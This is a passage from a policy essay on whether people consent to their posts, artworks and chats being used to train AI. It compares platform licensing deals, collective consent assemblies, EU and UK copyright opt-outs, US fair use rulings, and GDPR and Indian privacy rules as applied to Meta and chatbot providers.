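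One argument for letting Reddit bargain on its users' behalf is that it can impose conditions on Google, which no single commenter could. According to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024), licensees may not use posts to identify people for background checks or to train spam generators, and may not archive content that users have deleted. The archiving ban gives users a limited way to withdraw, which their own agreement with Reddit does not. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said he wanted "clear terms so that everybody knows what's going on".

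An agent normally works for the people it represents, but Reddit's users neither chose it to license their posts nor share in the fee. Its executives answer to shareholders, who want more deals. When Reddit announced no new AI licence with its results in July 2026, its shares fell 21 per cent in a day, their worst fall ever, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). A platform in that position will rarely refuse a well-paid deal on its users' behalf.

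The licence also affects people who never accepted it, because each user promises to hold all the rights needed to grant it. A fan who reposts the heron on a subreddit therefore claims to license the illustrator's drawing and the neighbour's face for AI training. If that claim is false, the fan could be liable, but a developer who relies on Reddit's licence still has no permission from the illustrator.

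Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, made similar deals with Google and OpenAI. OpenAI gained access to the site's data and to programmers' feedback, while Stack Overflow gained the use of OpenAI's expertise, according to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*. Some contributors tried to withdraw their answers. The site does not let users delete them, so one user replaced their highest-rated answers with a protest message. According to the user's comments, quoted by ITPro, moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. Tom's Hardware reported that other protesters invoked the European right to have personal data erased and asked why ChatGPT could not name the sources of its answers.

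The company replied that contributions were "perpetually and irrevocably licensed" to it. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, called the deletions unacceptable and put the protesters in the "low hundreds" among 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. That comparison proves little, because many of the 100 million presumably read answers without ever writing any, and suspending protesters discourages others from joining in. Sarah Gilbert, a Reddit moderator who studies online communities, told ABC News that most people have no idea anyone is using their data.

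Stack Overflow has a good reason to keep old answers online, since thousands of programmers may depend on a single one, but that reason does not apply to training. If an answer's author asked, the company could exclude it from what it licenses to OpenAI and still leave it up for readers.

Reddit did not punish its protesters, and could not easily have done so, because volunteer moderators run its forums. In 2023, moderators made more than 8,000 subreddits private. Ajmani and colleagues count this blackout among the protests over AI, although it was mainly about what Reddit would charge independent apps for access. The blackout showed that moderators have power as a group, but they also closed the forums to members who may have disagreed.

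More recently, Reddit has been shutting out those who do not pay. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company decided to end the feeds that let people follow new posts in other software, and that its public interface for outside programs will close in March 2027. Moderators objected that they rely on these tools. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes an Axios report that Huffman wants to keep bots away from Reddit's "proprietary data", though users still own their posts. These blocks protect posts from unlicensed scraping, which some users will welcome. But Reddit decides whom to block and will lift the block for a fee, and a user who wants her posts in every free research dataset has as little say as one who wants them in none.

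### Reluctant contributors

Ajmani and colleagues based their idea of the "reluctant data contributor" on interviews with people subject to such arrangements. The term describes someone who would withdraw from AI training if she had enough information and a real choice. One example is the volunteer moderator who saw no option except leaving her community and told them that she had no "sort of voice".

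None of the interviewees objected to deliberately taking part in AI research, but they were troubled to learn that something they had done for another reason had become training data. One woman had labelled photographs for small payments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework. She stopped when a batch of border-crossing pictures made her wonder who would use the labels, and she later became a campaigner for data workers.

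Even explicit agreement could fail people. A paid content moderator accepted her job after recruiters showed her samples and warned that it might be slightly challenging. She then had to watch videos of the war in her home country. A mental health specialist hired to label therapy sessions knew what she was training and was glad to do it. If a session was too distressing, she could turn it down and receive another. Platforms lack a similar way to refuse particular uses, because they ask for consent to everything once, when a person joins. A setting that let users keep their posts out of training deals would come closer to the specialist's arrangement, but it would not help a neighbour who appears in someone else's picture.

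### Deciding as a group

Contributors could instead appoint someone to decide for them. A data cooperative is an organisation owned by its members, who manage their data together. Illustrators could form one, elect a board, license their pictures together and divide the income. The board would have the authority that Reddit lacks, because members joined for that purpose and could replace the board or leave. It would also have some bargaining power, since a developer who can ignore one illustrator may not want to lose the work of ten thousand. But it could decide only for its members, and a developer could use other people's pictures instead.

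Union members make a similar bargain, accepting joint decisions in return for greater strength. Hollywood writers, for instance, have gone on strike over AI. It is less clear that this model suits people who contribute data, because union members typically share an employer and working conditions, while a patient on a health forum and an illustrator have less in common. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Clicks to Consensus* that a few large technology companies dominate the internet, so users face similar problems and deal with the same companies.

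One proposal is the consent assembly, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used for abortion and same-sex marriage. A regulator or a company would request one. A neutral organiser, perhaps the national data protection authority, would invite a large random sample of people, typically 10,000 to 30,000, and draw a panel of 30 to 200 from those who volunteered. The panel would match the population by age, sex, income and so on, and perhaps also by attitudes to privacy. Anyone with a professional interest would be ineligible. Members would hear from companies, lawyers and independent experts, then deliberate on one purpose at a time, such as training image generators, because a separate assembly for every company would be impractical.

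The panel could accept the use, reject it, or accept it on conditions, such as who may hold the data and for how long. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of members support. Regulators and companies would have to explain any departure from them. A new panel would reconsider the decision when technology or law changed. Unlike Reddit's perpetual licence, the decision could lapse, though a later refusal would affect only future models.

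In Kyi and colleagues' worked example, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for users' pictures. The main assembly includes people who have never used the platforms, since they may appear in other people's photographs, so someone in the neighbour's position would have a voice. A second assembly consists of women and racialised people, because AI systems have often harmed those groups. The main assembly refuses the offer because users could not have foreseen generative AI when they accepted the terms. Kyi and colleagues invented this outcome, and nobody has yet run such an assembly, so the example explains the procedure but does not predict a result. Evidence from ordinary citizens' assemblies suggests that broad agreement is possible. In one study they cite, three-quarters of the proposals had the support of more than 90 per cent of members.

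One objection is that a majority would bind people who disagree. If the assembly accepted training, a hundred strangers would have consented for the illustrator. Kyi and colleagues concede that individual choice would suffer and that a collective decision fits badly with the GDPR's requirement of specific consent. They suggest that assemblies could set defaults for individuals to accept or change. Dissenters could then opt out, and groups with special concerns could hold their own assemblies.

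An opt-out resolves the objection for the illustrator only if she hears about the decision and her refusal is applied to every copy of the drawing. The neighbour, who may not know that the drawing is online, cannot use the opt-out. Without an opt-out, the assembly would be making law for everyone, and a randomly chosen panel has a weaker claim to do that than a parliament that voters can remove.

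Suppose 70 per cent of members would allow training if developers paid for it. Under the 75 per cent rule, the assembly would recommend nothing, and the existing law would decide. If that law were opt-in, the other 30 per cent would in effect have blocked the training. If it were opt-out, developers could go ahead without paying.

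## Copyright law and the right to opt out

EU copyright law is currently opt-out. A company may copy the heron illustration to train an image generator unless the illustrator, or someone entitled to act for her, has refused in the way the law requires.

### Silence as permission

Under copyright law, silence ordinarily counts as a refusal. An illustrator, for example, has the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copies of her drawing, and training involves copying. The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market created two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends.

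Article 3 lets research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums, make copies for scientific research of anything they can lawfully access. Rights holders cannot refuse, and any contract term that forbids the copying is unenforceable.

Article 4 lets everyone else, including companies, mine works for any purpose. They too must have lawful access, and they may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. But the article does not apply to works whose owners have expressly reserved their rights "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the open web means in machine-readable form. Lawyers call this a rights reservation.

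Under Article 4, the legislature gives permission to use creative works, and an illustrator can only cancel that permission for her own work. The rule does not assume that she agreed if she says nothing. Its defenders can therefore argue, from democratic lawmaking, that it never needed her consent. The further claim that she consented by not objecting holds only if she had a real opportunity to object.

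The meaning of "machine-readable" is still disputed. The directive's preamble mentions a website's terms and conditions, which are usually written in ordinary prose. In Kneschke's case against LAION, the lower court was inclined to accept a refusal in prose because software could by then understand it, but the appeal judges were not. On their stricter reading, a prose refusal that would bind a human visitor has no effect on a crawler.

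### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting rights reservations, wherever the training took place, and to publish a summary of the training content. Under the official template, the summary lists the largest web domains in the data, roughly the top tenth by volume. It would probably show that a developer had used a big picture agency, but the illustrator's portfolio would almost certainly be too small to appear.

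A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Its signatories promise to follow robots.txt, according to *Copyright & AI* (De Champris, 2026), an article published by a project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. They also promise to follow other protocols that standards bodies adopt, or that are widely used and "generally agreed" after EU-level discussions. The code requires them to keep their crawlers off piracy sites and not to bypass paywalls. It also encourages companies that run search engines to make sure that refusing training does not hurt a site in their search results. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta declined.

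### Like Company v Google

In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar became the first adviser or judge at the EU's highest court to say whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models. He is one of the Court of Justice's advocates general, independent lawyers who propose solutions to the judges.

In July 2023 one of the Hungarian news portals run by Like Company reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that somebody later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, and Gemini added the dimensions of a pool and the worries of local critics, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued Google for using its articles in Gemini's answers and in training. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two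 of them about training.

Szpunar advised the judges not to answer those two questions because he thought them hypothetical. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), a press release, gives his reasons. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the company was relying on press publishers' special right over the "online use" of their publications, which he thinks does not include training. The second reason would not stop the illustrator, who could rely on ordinary copyright, which covers copying of any kind. The first might well stop her, since she would have to show that a particular company had trained on the heron.

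Szpunar then answered the questions anyway, for completeness. He thought the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works, but Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two limits he placed on it. Developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get round technical barriers, and they must respect rightsholders' reservations (opt-outs). Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, along with Google-Extended, a label that site owners can add to robots.txt to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. He thought even a reservation in a site's terms of service could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

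Lee and colleagues found that the most common sign of refusal was a scraping ban in a host's terms. If crawlers can now interpret prose well enough, as language models plainly can, many refusals that the Hamburg appeal judges would have ignored might start to count. It is less clear that a general ban on scraping "expressly" reserves the right to mine, and many of those hosts only store files for other people's websites.

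Some scholars think the exception should not cover generative uses. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that applying it to them conflicts with the three-step test. This rule in international and EU law confines copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. The argument is strongest where a model's output replaces the work. Szpunar considered the same test and concluded that it did not change his reading of the exception. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the copying alone or together with what the model later produces. Judged alone, the copying seems fairly harmless, because people don't look at the training copies.

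The judges often follow the advocate general's opinion, but it does not bind them, and they have not set a date for their ruling. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that his views on the hypothetical matters are sometimes only provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the judges take his advice and reject the training questions as hypothetical, they will not need to address training, and the law will rest on a passage that he called provisional.

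### Whether leaving a door open is consent

The rest of the opinion concerns grounding, in which a chatbot fetches web pages to answer a question when someone asks it. Szpunar thinks a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights by getting past a barrier to reach an article, or by keeping so close to the article's wording that readers no longer need the original. Anyone is still free to repeat the facts. He doubts that the dolphin summary, much of which Gemini had made up, met this test.

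Google had argued that a publisher that leaves articles open to all has implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers. Szpunar rejected this. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, his reason was that Google uses the same bots to collect pages for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may also affect how its site appears in search. If opting out can lose a publisher readers, its failure to opt out is weak evidence of consent.

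Schrepel, who writes on competition law, thinks Szpunar then forgot his own point. A few paragraphs later, Szpunar writes that publishers who can block scraping are in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news. But a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another, while the publisher may lose most of its visitors. Schrepel counts 34 points in the opinion with claims about the market, 18 of them without a source, though he accepts that several are standard. His criticism seems right for a small publisher like Like Company, but weaker for a large, well-known newspaper with subscribers. It also applies less to training, because Google's separate label lets a site refuse training without leaving search.

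### Attempts to change the rule

Szpunar was interpreting existing law, and several European institutions were already arguing over whether to change it. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted for a report calling for a European register of every copyrighted work used to train AI, including whether the artists had opted out, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). The vote has no legal force, because only the European Commission can propose EU legislation. The Commission has so far defended the present rule. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, insists that training benefits from the exception, while Parliament is exploring whether to make developers buy licences.

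Many European writers' and artists' organisations want more than a register. They say that the lawmakers of 2019 did not have generative AI in mind, and that developers should ask permission first and pay.

The Commission has concentrated on how people can refuse. Early in 2026 it asked for views on which opt-out methods to include in a list of generally agreed ones that signatories of the code would have to follow. It planned to settle the matter in two workshops. De Champris reports that participants disagreed at the first, in June, and that the Commission postponed the second. He complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. His publisher is a project of such an association, so he has an interest in the matter, but the complaint would be fair if developers really had little voice.

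The Commission looked at seven ways of opting out, and De Champris considers none of them adequate. One of the two he criticises most, the TDM Reservation Protocol, came from French publishers. The other records the creator's wishes in the file's metadata, so that in principle a refusal stays with a picture when a fan reposts it. He objects that software routinely strips out metadata, that anyone can alter it, and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. Lee and colleagues' findings partly support him, since few of the pictures they examined had a copyright entry in their metadata. But robots.txt, which he prefers, is no use for a reposted picture.

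Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, supports opt-outs but thinks the present ones do not work. Its submission to a later Commission consultation, *Key Issues* (2026), complains that there is no agreed standard and that developers do not respect existing tools, including robots.txt. It asks for a standard, an EU registry of opt-outs and a levy to support the sources of open information. It also wants a wider research exception under Article 3, which nobody can opt out of. Its proposals would give individuals a better way to refuse companies but less say over public-interest research.

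*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for and the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, commissioned, makes the economic case against requiring permission first. It estimates that by 2035 the opt-out rule would give the EU €942 billion more output than an opt-in rule, or 79 per cent of the €1.2 trillion gain from an exception with no opt-out. Biga's main reason is the cost of reaching agreements. If every piece of content needs separate permission, so many people can refuse that the material goes unused, even when most of them would have agreed.

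The Common Pile's shortage of ordinary web pages suggests that this mechanism is real, but the sums are uncertain. They depend on how much an opt-in rule would slow AI development and how much AI adds to the economy, and neither is known precisely enough to support a figure as exact as €942 billion. The remaining €258 billion, which Biga gives as the cost of letting people refuse, seems high given Fan and colleagues' finding that refusals barely reduced a small model's overall performance, though larger models might lose more.

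The European Copyright Society is a group of academics that, according to Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, no interested party funds or instructs. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in Like Company warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences and AI services run by foreign multinationals, without settling whether creators consent or who gets the money. Reddit's deals suggest a similar risk. A duty to buy licences can mean that developers pay platforms while the people who wrote the posts have no more say than before.

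### Britain considers an opt-out and drops it

Britain left the EU before it had to adopt the 2019 directive. Its own law, from 2014, allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. A company that copies the heron in Britain to train a commercial model therefore needs the illustrator's permission, which makes British law opt-in.

In December 2024 the government proposed to change this. Its consultation, which ran until February 2025, set out four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, allow mining with no opt-out, or allow mining with an opt-out. The government preferred the last option, which resembled the EU's rule, together with a duty on developers to be open about what they had used. It received more than 11,500 responses. Of those who answered through the online form, 88 per cent wanted licences in all cases and 3 per cent chose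 the government's option.

Respondents were self-selected, and creators' groups had urged their members to take part, so these figures are a poor guide to British public opinion. They do show that the people whose agreement the scheme was supposed to respect overwhelmingly disliked it. Their usual complaint was that an opt-out makes creators work repeatedly to keep rights the law already gives them. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option, and left the law as it was.

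Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London, but dropped its main claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, and Getty obtained permission to appeal that point. Under that ruling, a developer can train abroad on a photographer's pictures without her permission and then offer the model to British customers. An opt-in rule that covers only training in Britain would therefore mainly affect developers who train there.

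### Fair use in the United States

American law has no specific exception for text and data mining and no opt-out. It has fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the work's market. A copyright owner's refusal has almost no bearing on the outcome. In 1994 the Supreme Court considered a rap group that had parodied a song after asking for permission and being refused. It held that neither the request nor the refusal counted against the group, because a fair use needs no permission.

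Three rulings in 2025 gave three different answers on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of summaries of court decisions that it copied to train a competing legal research tool, which did not generate text. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, which heard the case in December.

In June Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case three authors brought against the developer of the chatbot Claude. He held that training on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". He also held that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. He compared the complaint that Claude would produce competing works to objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write.

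Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors had not offered evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, and he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because no child can produce endless competing books. Two judges in the same courthouse thus disagreed on the question raised by the heron example, whether a model that learns from a work is like an art student.

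Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated copies, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. A judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement compensated authors for how Anthropic had obtained their books and did not license future training. It covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time.

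The settlement was itself opt-out, binding every author in the group who did not withdraw by a deadline. But American class action rules require the lawyers to send individual notice to everyone they can reasonably identify, explaining what staying silent will mean, whereas no developer had sent these authors anything before copying their books.

### When silence counts as consent

Silence is sometimes a way of agreeing. The political philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells a board that he will move the next meeting unless someone objects. If nobody does, everyone present has consented. Simmons thinks this works because people know they have been asked, have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and will not suffer badly for objecting.

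An opt-out for training data needs to meet four conditions. Contributors must be notified, refusing must be easy, and they must not lose anything important by refusing. A refusal must also have some effect on copies already made, because a model may exist before anyone objects and most people will hear about the practice only after it has happened.

| Regime | Notice | Easy refusal | Effect on earlier copies | No penalty for refusing |
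|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Fails | Partly passes | Mostly fails | Partly passes |
| EU, Article 3 | Fails | Fails: no refusal possible | Fails | Does not arise |
| Britain, the proposal of 2024 | Partly passes | Depended on tools not yet built | Left open | Left open |
| United States, fair use | Fails | Fails: a refusal has no legal force | Fails, apart from pirated files in one settlement | Does not arise |

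The table omits Britain's present law because commercial training there requires permission, so nobody has to decide what silence means. The research exceptions in Britain and the EU are not based on consent, so their defenders have to argue that research serves the public and that an elected legislature approved the exceptions. Defenders of fair use must likewise point to the benefits of training, since an American author's objection makes no difference.

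Only Article 4 comes close to passing, and it does worst on notice. Nobody tells the illustrator that the exception exists or that a crawler has visited. The published summary of training data appears only after the data has been collected, and it describes domains rather than individual drawings. Most artists in the survey mentioned earlier had never heard of robots.txt. Unlike the board members in Simmons's example, who hear the chairman ask for objections, artists may never learn that they can object.

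Opting out is easy for someone who runs her own website and knows which file to edit. It is hard for an artist whose hosting service will not let her edit that file, and nearly impossible once other people have reposted her picture. Privacy law has a separate right to object, which may help some contributors when the material is about them.

Article 4 allows a company to keep the copies it makes for as long as mining requires. Arguably, a later reservation should end that permission, but the article does not plainly say so, and the usual reading is that a reservation counts only if it was in place at the time of copying. The developers of Apertus showed that it is possible to do more when they applied recent refusals to old crawls. No regime requires anyone to withdraw a finished model because a contributor has since refused.

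The test about penalties gives a mixed result. A site can use Google-Extended and stay in search, an outcome the code of practice encourages but does not require. A publisher who also wants to stay out of chatbot answers may face the choice that Szpunar described.

The register that Parliament wants, or the registry that Creative Commons proposes, could improve the second result considerably if it listed works instead of web addresses. The illustrator would enter the heron once, and developers would check their pictures against the list, wherever they had found them. Someone would have to verify that she drew it, or a stranger could use the registry to block other people's work. The registry would do little about notice, because she would still need to learn that it existed. If she never did, the law would by default let developers keep her work in their training data without her consent.

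## Privacy law and the right to object

The neighbour fishing in the illustrator's second heron drawing has no copyright in it, so he has no rights to reserve. Privacy law still protects him. In the EU, that means the GDPR, which covers any information about an identifiable person, whoever produced it, including his recognisable face and the illustrator's forum post about her injured hand.

Developers who train on public posts usually choose legitimate interest from the six grounds on which the GDPR lets a company use personal data. This ground lets them use the data without asking permission, provided they pass a three-step test, and it gives people a right to object. To a contributor, the right to object looks much like copyright's opt-out, but the company has to justify its use of the data even if nobody objects.

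### The three-step test

The best-documented example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In May 2025 it began training AI models on the public posts, comments, photos and videos of its adult European users, including material posted in earlier years.

The company must first have a lawful and specific purpose, which can be commercial, and few companies fail at this step. Meta's purpose was to develop and improve its AI products. According to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), Meta also uses the posts to train Llama, a language model that people use outside Meta's networks.

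The next test is necessity, meaning whether the company could achieve the same thing in a less intrusive way. In June 2024, Meta argued that without Europeans' public posts its models would understand European languages and cultures poorly, ABC News reported in *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. The argument is stronger for slang and current topics than for languages in general. The Apertus team covered many languages without Meta's archive, though the web pages it used also contained personal data.

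The last step weighs the company's interest against the person's interests and rights. The outcome depends on how sensitive the information is, how its use could affect the person, what safeguards the company has added, and whether people could reasonably expect the use given their relationship with the company. Someone who joined Facebook in 2009 to keep up with cousins may have expected advertisements, but is unlikely to have expected their posts to train a language model. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says that people do not usually expect companies to train models on their data, which counts against the developer.

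The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that a developer can rely on legitimate interest for training if it passes all three steps of the test. Some critics agree, including EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, which calls legitimate interest an acceptable basis when companies apply the test correctly. The dispute is mostly about whether companies apply it correctly.

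Article 21 of the GDPR adds the right to object, but a person must give grounds relating to her own situation, and the company may continue if it can show compelling reasons that override hers. Direct marketing is the only case in which a company must always stop. Meta goes further than the article requires by accepting objections without reasons.

### How Meta's training went ahead

Meta announced its plan in mid-2024. The Vienna campaign group noyb, led by the privacy activist Max Schrems, complained to 11 national regulators. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters there. The Commission questioned the plan's legal basis and whether Meta had informed users clearly. Meta then postponed the project, according to an account circulated by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin.

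Meta tried again in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan now covered adults' public posts and comments as well as their questions to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Meta promised to notify users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form, and to honour the objections it had received the year before. noyb sent a letter demanding that Meta stop, and Meta replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025).

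A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block the training. On 23 May, four days before the start, the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose and that nothing less intrusive would work as well. In weighing Meta's interests against those of users, it took into account that the posts were already public, and that users knew of the plan and could object or make their posts private. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges made only a summary assessment. The Irish regulator had already reacted favourably after Meta improved its notices and made objecting easier, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that Hamburg's commissioner remained critical.

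Tobias Judin of Norway's data protection authority told the news agency NTB that companies should, as a rule of thumb, get consent before training on personal data (Digi.no, *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder*, 2026). He said an opt-out may be enough if the information is less sensitive or the model serves an important purpose. He called Meta's reliance on an opt-out controversial. A complaint against it in Ireland was still open in November 2026.

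The objection form takes about a minute to complete, and Meta confirms the objection in the app or by email. According to HmbBfDI, an objection applies only to future training and does not cover anything that other people post. If a fan of the illustrator puts the drawing of the neighbour on Instagram, only the fan's objection keeps it out of training, although the neighbour can ask the fan to delete it. People without an account have a separate form that requires more details and supporting documents. Judin concluded that it is almost impossible to be sure that Meta is not using your data, even if you object and delete your accounts.

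### What Meta's users wanted

In June 2025 noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Seven per cent wanted their personal data used for AI training, 66 per cent did not, and 27 per cent did not care. Ten per cent of men wanted it, compared with 4 per cent of women.

In a separate question, 27 per cent of people said they had not heard of the plan. The figure happens to match the share who did not care, but these are different groups. The survey also tested Meta's own notices, with worse results. According to noyb (2025), 40 per cent of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app and 39 per cent of Facebook users remembered the email. Only 21 per cent of respondents aged 16 to 30 remembered Meta telling them, compared with 48 per cent of those over 60. noyb blames Meta for tucking the notification into a menu and giving the email a subject line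 that people would ignore. People also forget emails they have opened, so these figures probably understate how many saw a notice. But a notice that someone cannot recall weeks later did not give her much of a real chance to refuse.

noyb then argues that Meta loses the balancing test, because people who had never heard of the plan could not have expected it. This is a fair inference from the awareness figures. The 7 per cent is weaker evidence on that point, since people often expect things they do not want, such as advertisements. It is better evidence on a moral question: if two-thirds of users object to a practice, their silence cannot plausibly count as agreement.

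The poll's results call for caution because noyb commissioned it while considering a class action against Meta, and because asking whether people "want" a use may draw fewer yeses than asking whether they accept it in return for a free service. noyb also estimates that about 68 million Europeans never heard of the plan, which assumes that the rest of Europe resembles Germany. The arithmetic is also wrong, since 27 per cent of the 274 million users noyb counts is about 74 million.

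Meta and the regulators who accepted its plan can defend it without disputing the survey. Legitimate interest can allow a company to use data without asking for consent, and a majority's dislike of a use does not by itself decide whether the company's interests outweigh those of the people whose data it uses. Meta and the regulators argue that the data was public, that Meta gave notice and that anyone who minded could object. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the people who minded did object.

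### Counting the mistakes

Some people never act on their preferences, so an opt-out rule includes some who would rather stay out, and an opt-in rule excludes some who would gladly take part.

Suppose 1,000 people hold the views the survey found, so that 70 want their posts used, 660 do not and 270 do not care. Suppose a certain share of those with a preference act on it when the default goes against them. The 660 would have to object under opt-out, and the 70 would have to agree under opt-in.

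| Share who act on their preference | Opt-out: people used against their wishes | Opt-in: willing people left out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 594 | 63 |
| 20% | 528 | 56 |
| 50% | 330 | 35 |
| 90% | 66 | 7 |

At any given response rate, opt-out makes about nine times as many mistakes as opt-in, because there are about nine times as many unwilling people as willing ones. Even if nobody responded, opt-in would wrongly leave out only 70 people. Opt-out would make fewer mistakes than that only if more than 89 per cent of the unwilling objected.

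An objection form would probably miss some of the people who did not want their data used. If the people who had not heard of the plan were spread evenly across the three groups, 178 of the 660 unwilling people would not know they had anything to object to. Their data would be used for training even if everyone else who minded filled in the form.

Defenders of opt-out can fairly reply that the table ignores the 270 people who do not care. Using their posts wrongs nobody, yet an opt-in rule loses most of them, because people who do not care rarely fill in forms. If none of them opted in, and leaving them out also counted as a mistake, opt-out would make fewer mistakes than opt-in once more than about 54 per cent of people with a preference acted on it. The two rules differ even more in how much data they yield. When only 10 per cent act, Meta gets the posts of 934 people under opt-out and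 of 7 under opt-in.

Leaving out a willing person is also a different kind of mistake from including an unwilling one. A willing person whom the rule leaves out can say yes next month and will have lost very little, while an unwilling person can't undo a model's training on her posts. Leaving out willing people mainly harms the developer and whoever would have benefited from a better model. That matters if the model does a lot of good, but it sets back other people's plans rather than wronging the contributor.

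Meta could have avoided most of both kinds of mistake by asking every user one question, with two equally prominent buttons, the next time they opened the app. Based on the survey's figures, it would have kept the 70 and perhaps half of the 270. Schrems thinks Meta did not ask because it knew users would say no.

### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike public posts, conversations with a chatbot normally have no other readers, and people type things into them that they would never post, such as symptoms, quarrels and other people's messages. By the contextual integrity standard, training on these conversations needs more justification than training on public posts. But developers have a stronger argument from necessity, because they can learn how people use a model and where it fails better from real conversations than from anything on the open web.

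In 2025, training on users' chats was the default for the largest consumer chatbots. OpenAI could train on ChatGPT conversations unless a user switched the setting off, and Google had a similar arrangement for Gemini. Anthropic had previously left ordinary users' chats out of training, with a few exceptions such as feedback users sent in. In August 2025 it changed its terms and required existing users to choose, on a screen where the switch was already set to allow training. Anyone who allowed it also agreed to storage for up to five years instead of 30 days.

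Anthropic's screen gave better notice than Meta's emails, since nobody could keep using the service without seeing it. But its switch worked like a pre-ticked box, so this was also an opt-out. By contrast, none of the three companies trained on business customers' data unless those customers agreed. Business customers can bargain, and they evidently care about confidentiality. It is hard to see why a patient describing her symptoms should have a less protective default than a firm uploading its sales figures.

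Meta offered less choice than any of them. HmbBfDI reported in May 2025 that Meta trains on people's exchanges with Meta AI and gives them no way to object, even if they have already objected to the use of their posts. If Meta relies on legitimate interest for those exchanges, as it does for posts, this is hard to reconcile with Article 21. People can keep their exchanges out of training only by not using the chatbot. Some people willingly share their chats when a researcher asks for them, which is a reason to ask before using them.

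### India's narrower list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general legitimate-interest ground. A company needs consent under section 6 unless its purpose is among the "legitimate uses" in section 7, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats as the act's alternative to consent. These include medical emergencies, disasters, employment and certain state functions, but not commercial AI training. An Indian company therefore can't justify training on its users' private messages by weighing its own interests against theirs.

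The act does not apply to personal data that a person has made public herself, though it otherwise looks much stricter than European law. The example in the act is someone who blogs her views on social media. The act would mostly not cover Meta's training on users' own public posts, the most contested practice in Europe.

The two laws thus protect different people. The illustrator's signed post on an open forum has protection in Europe and almost none in India. Her chatbot conversations have more protection in India, because a developer would need her consent. The neighbour may also have more protection there, because he did not publish his own face. The rules India issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to meet most of the act's duties, so it is not yet clear how regulators will treat AI training.

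### Writing AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. A new article, 88c, would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to the industry group EAIF (2026), the proposal would keep the balancing test, require extra safeguards from developers, and give people a right to object that companies could not override.

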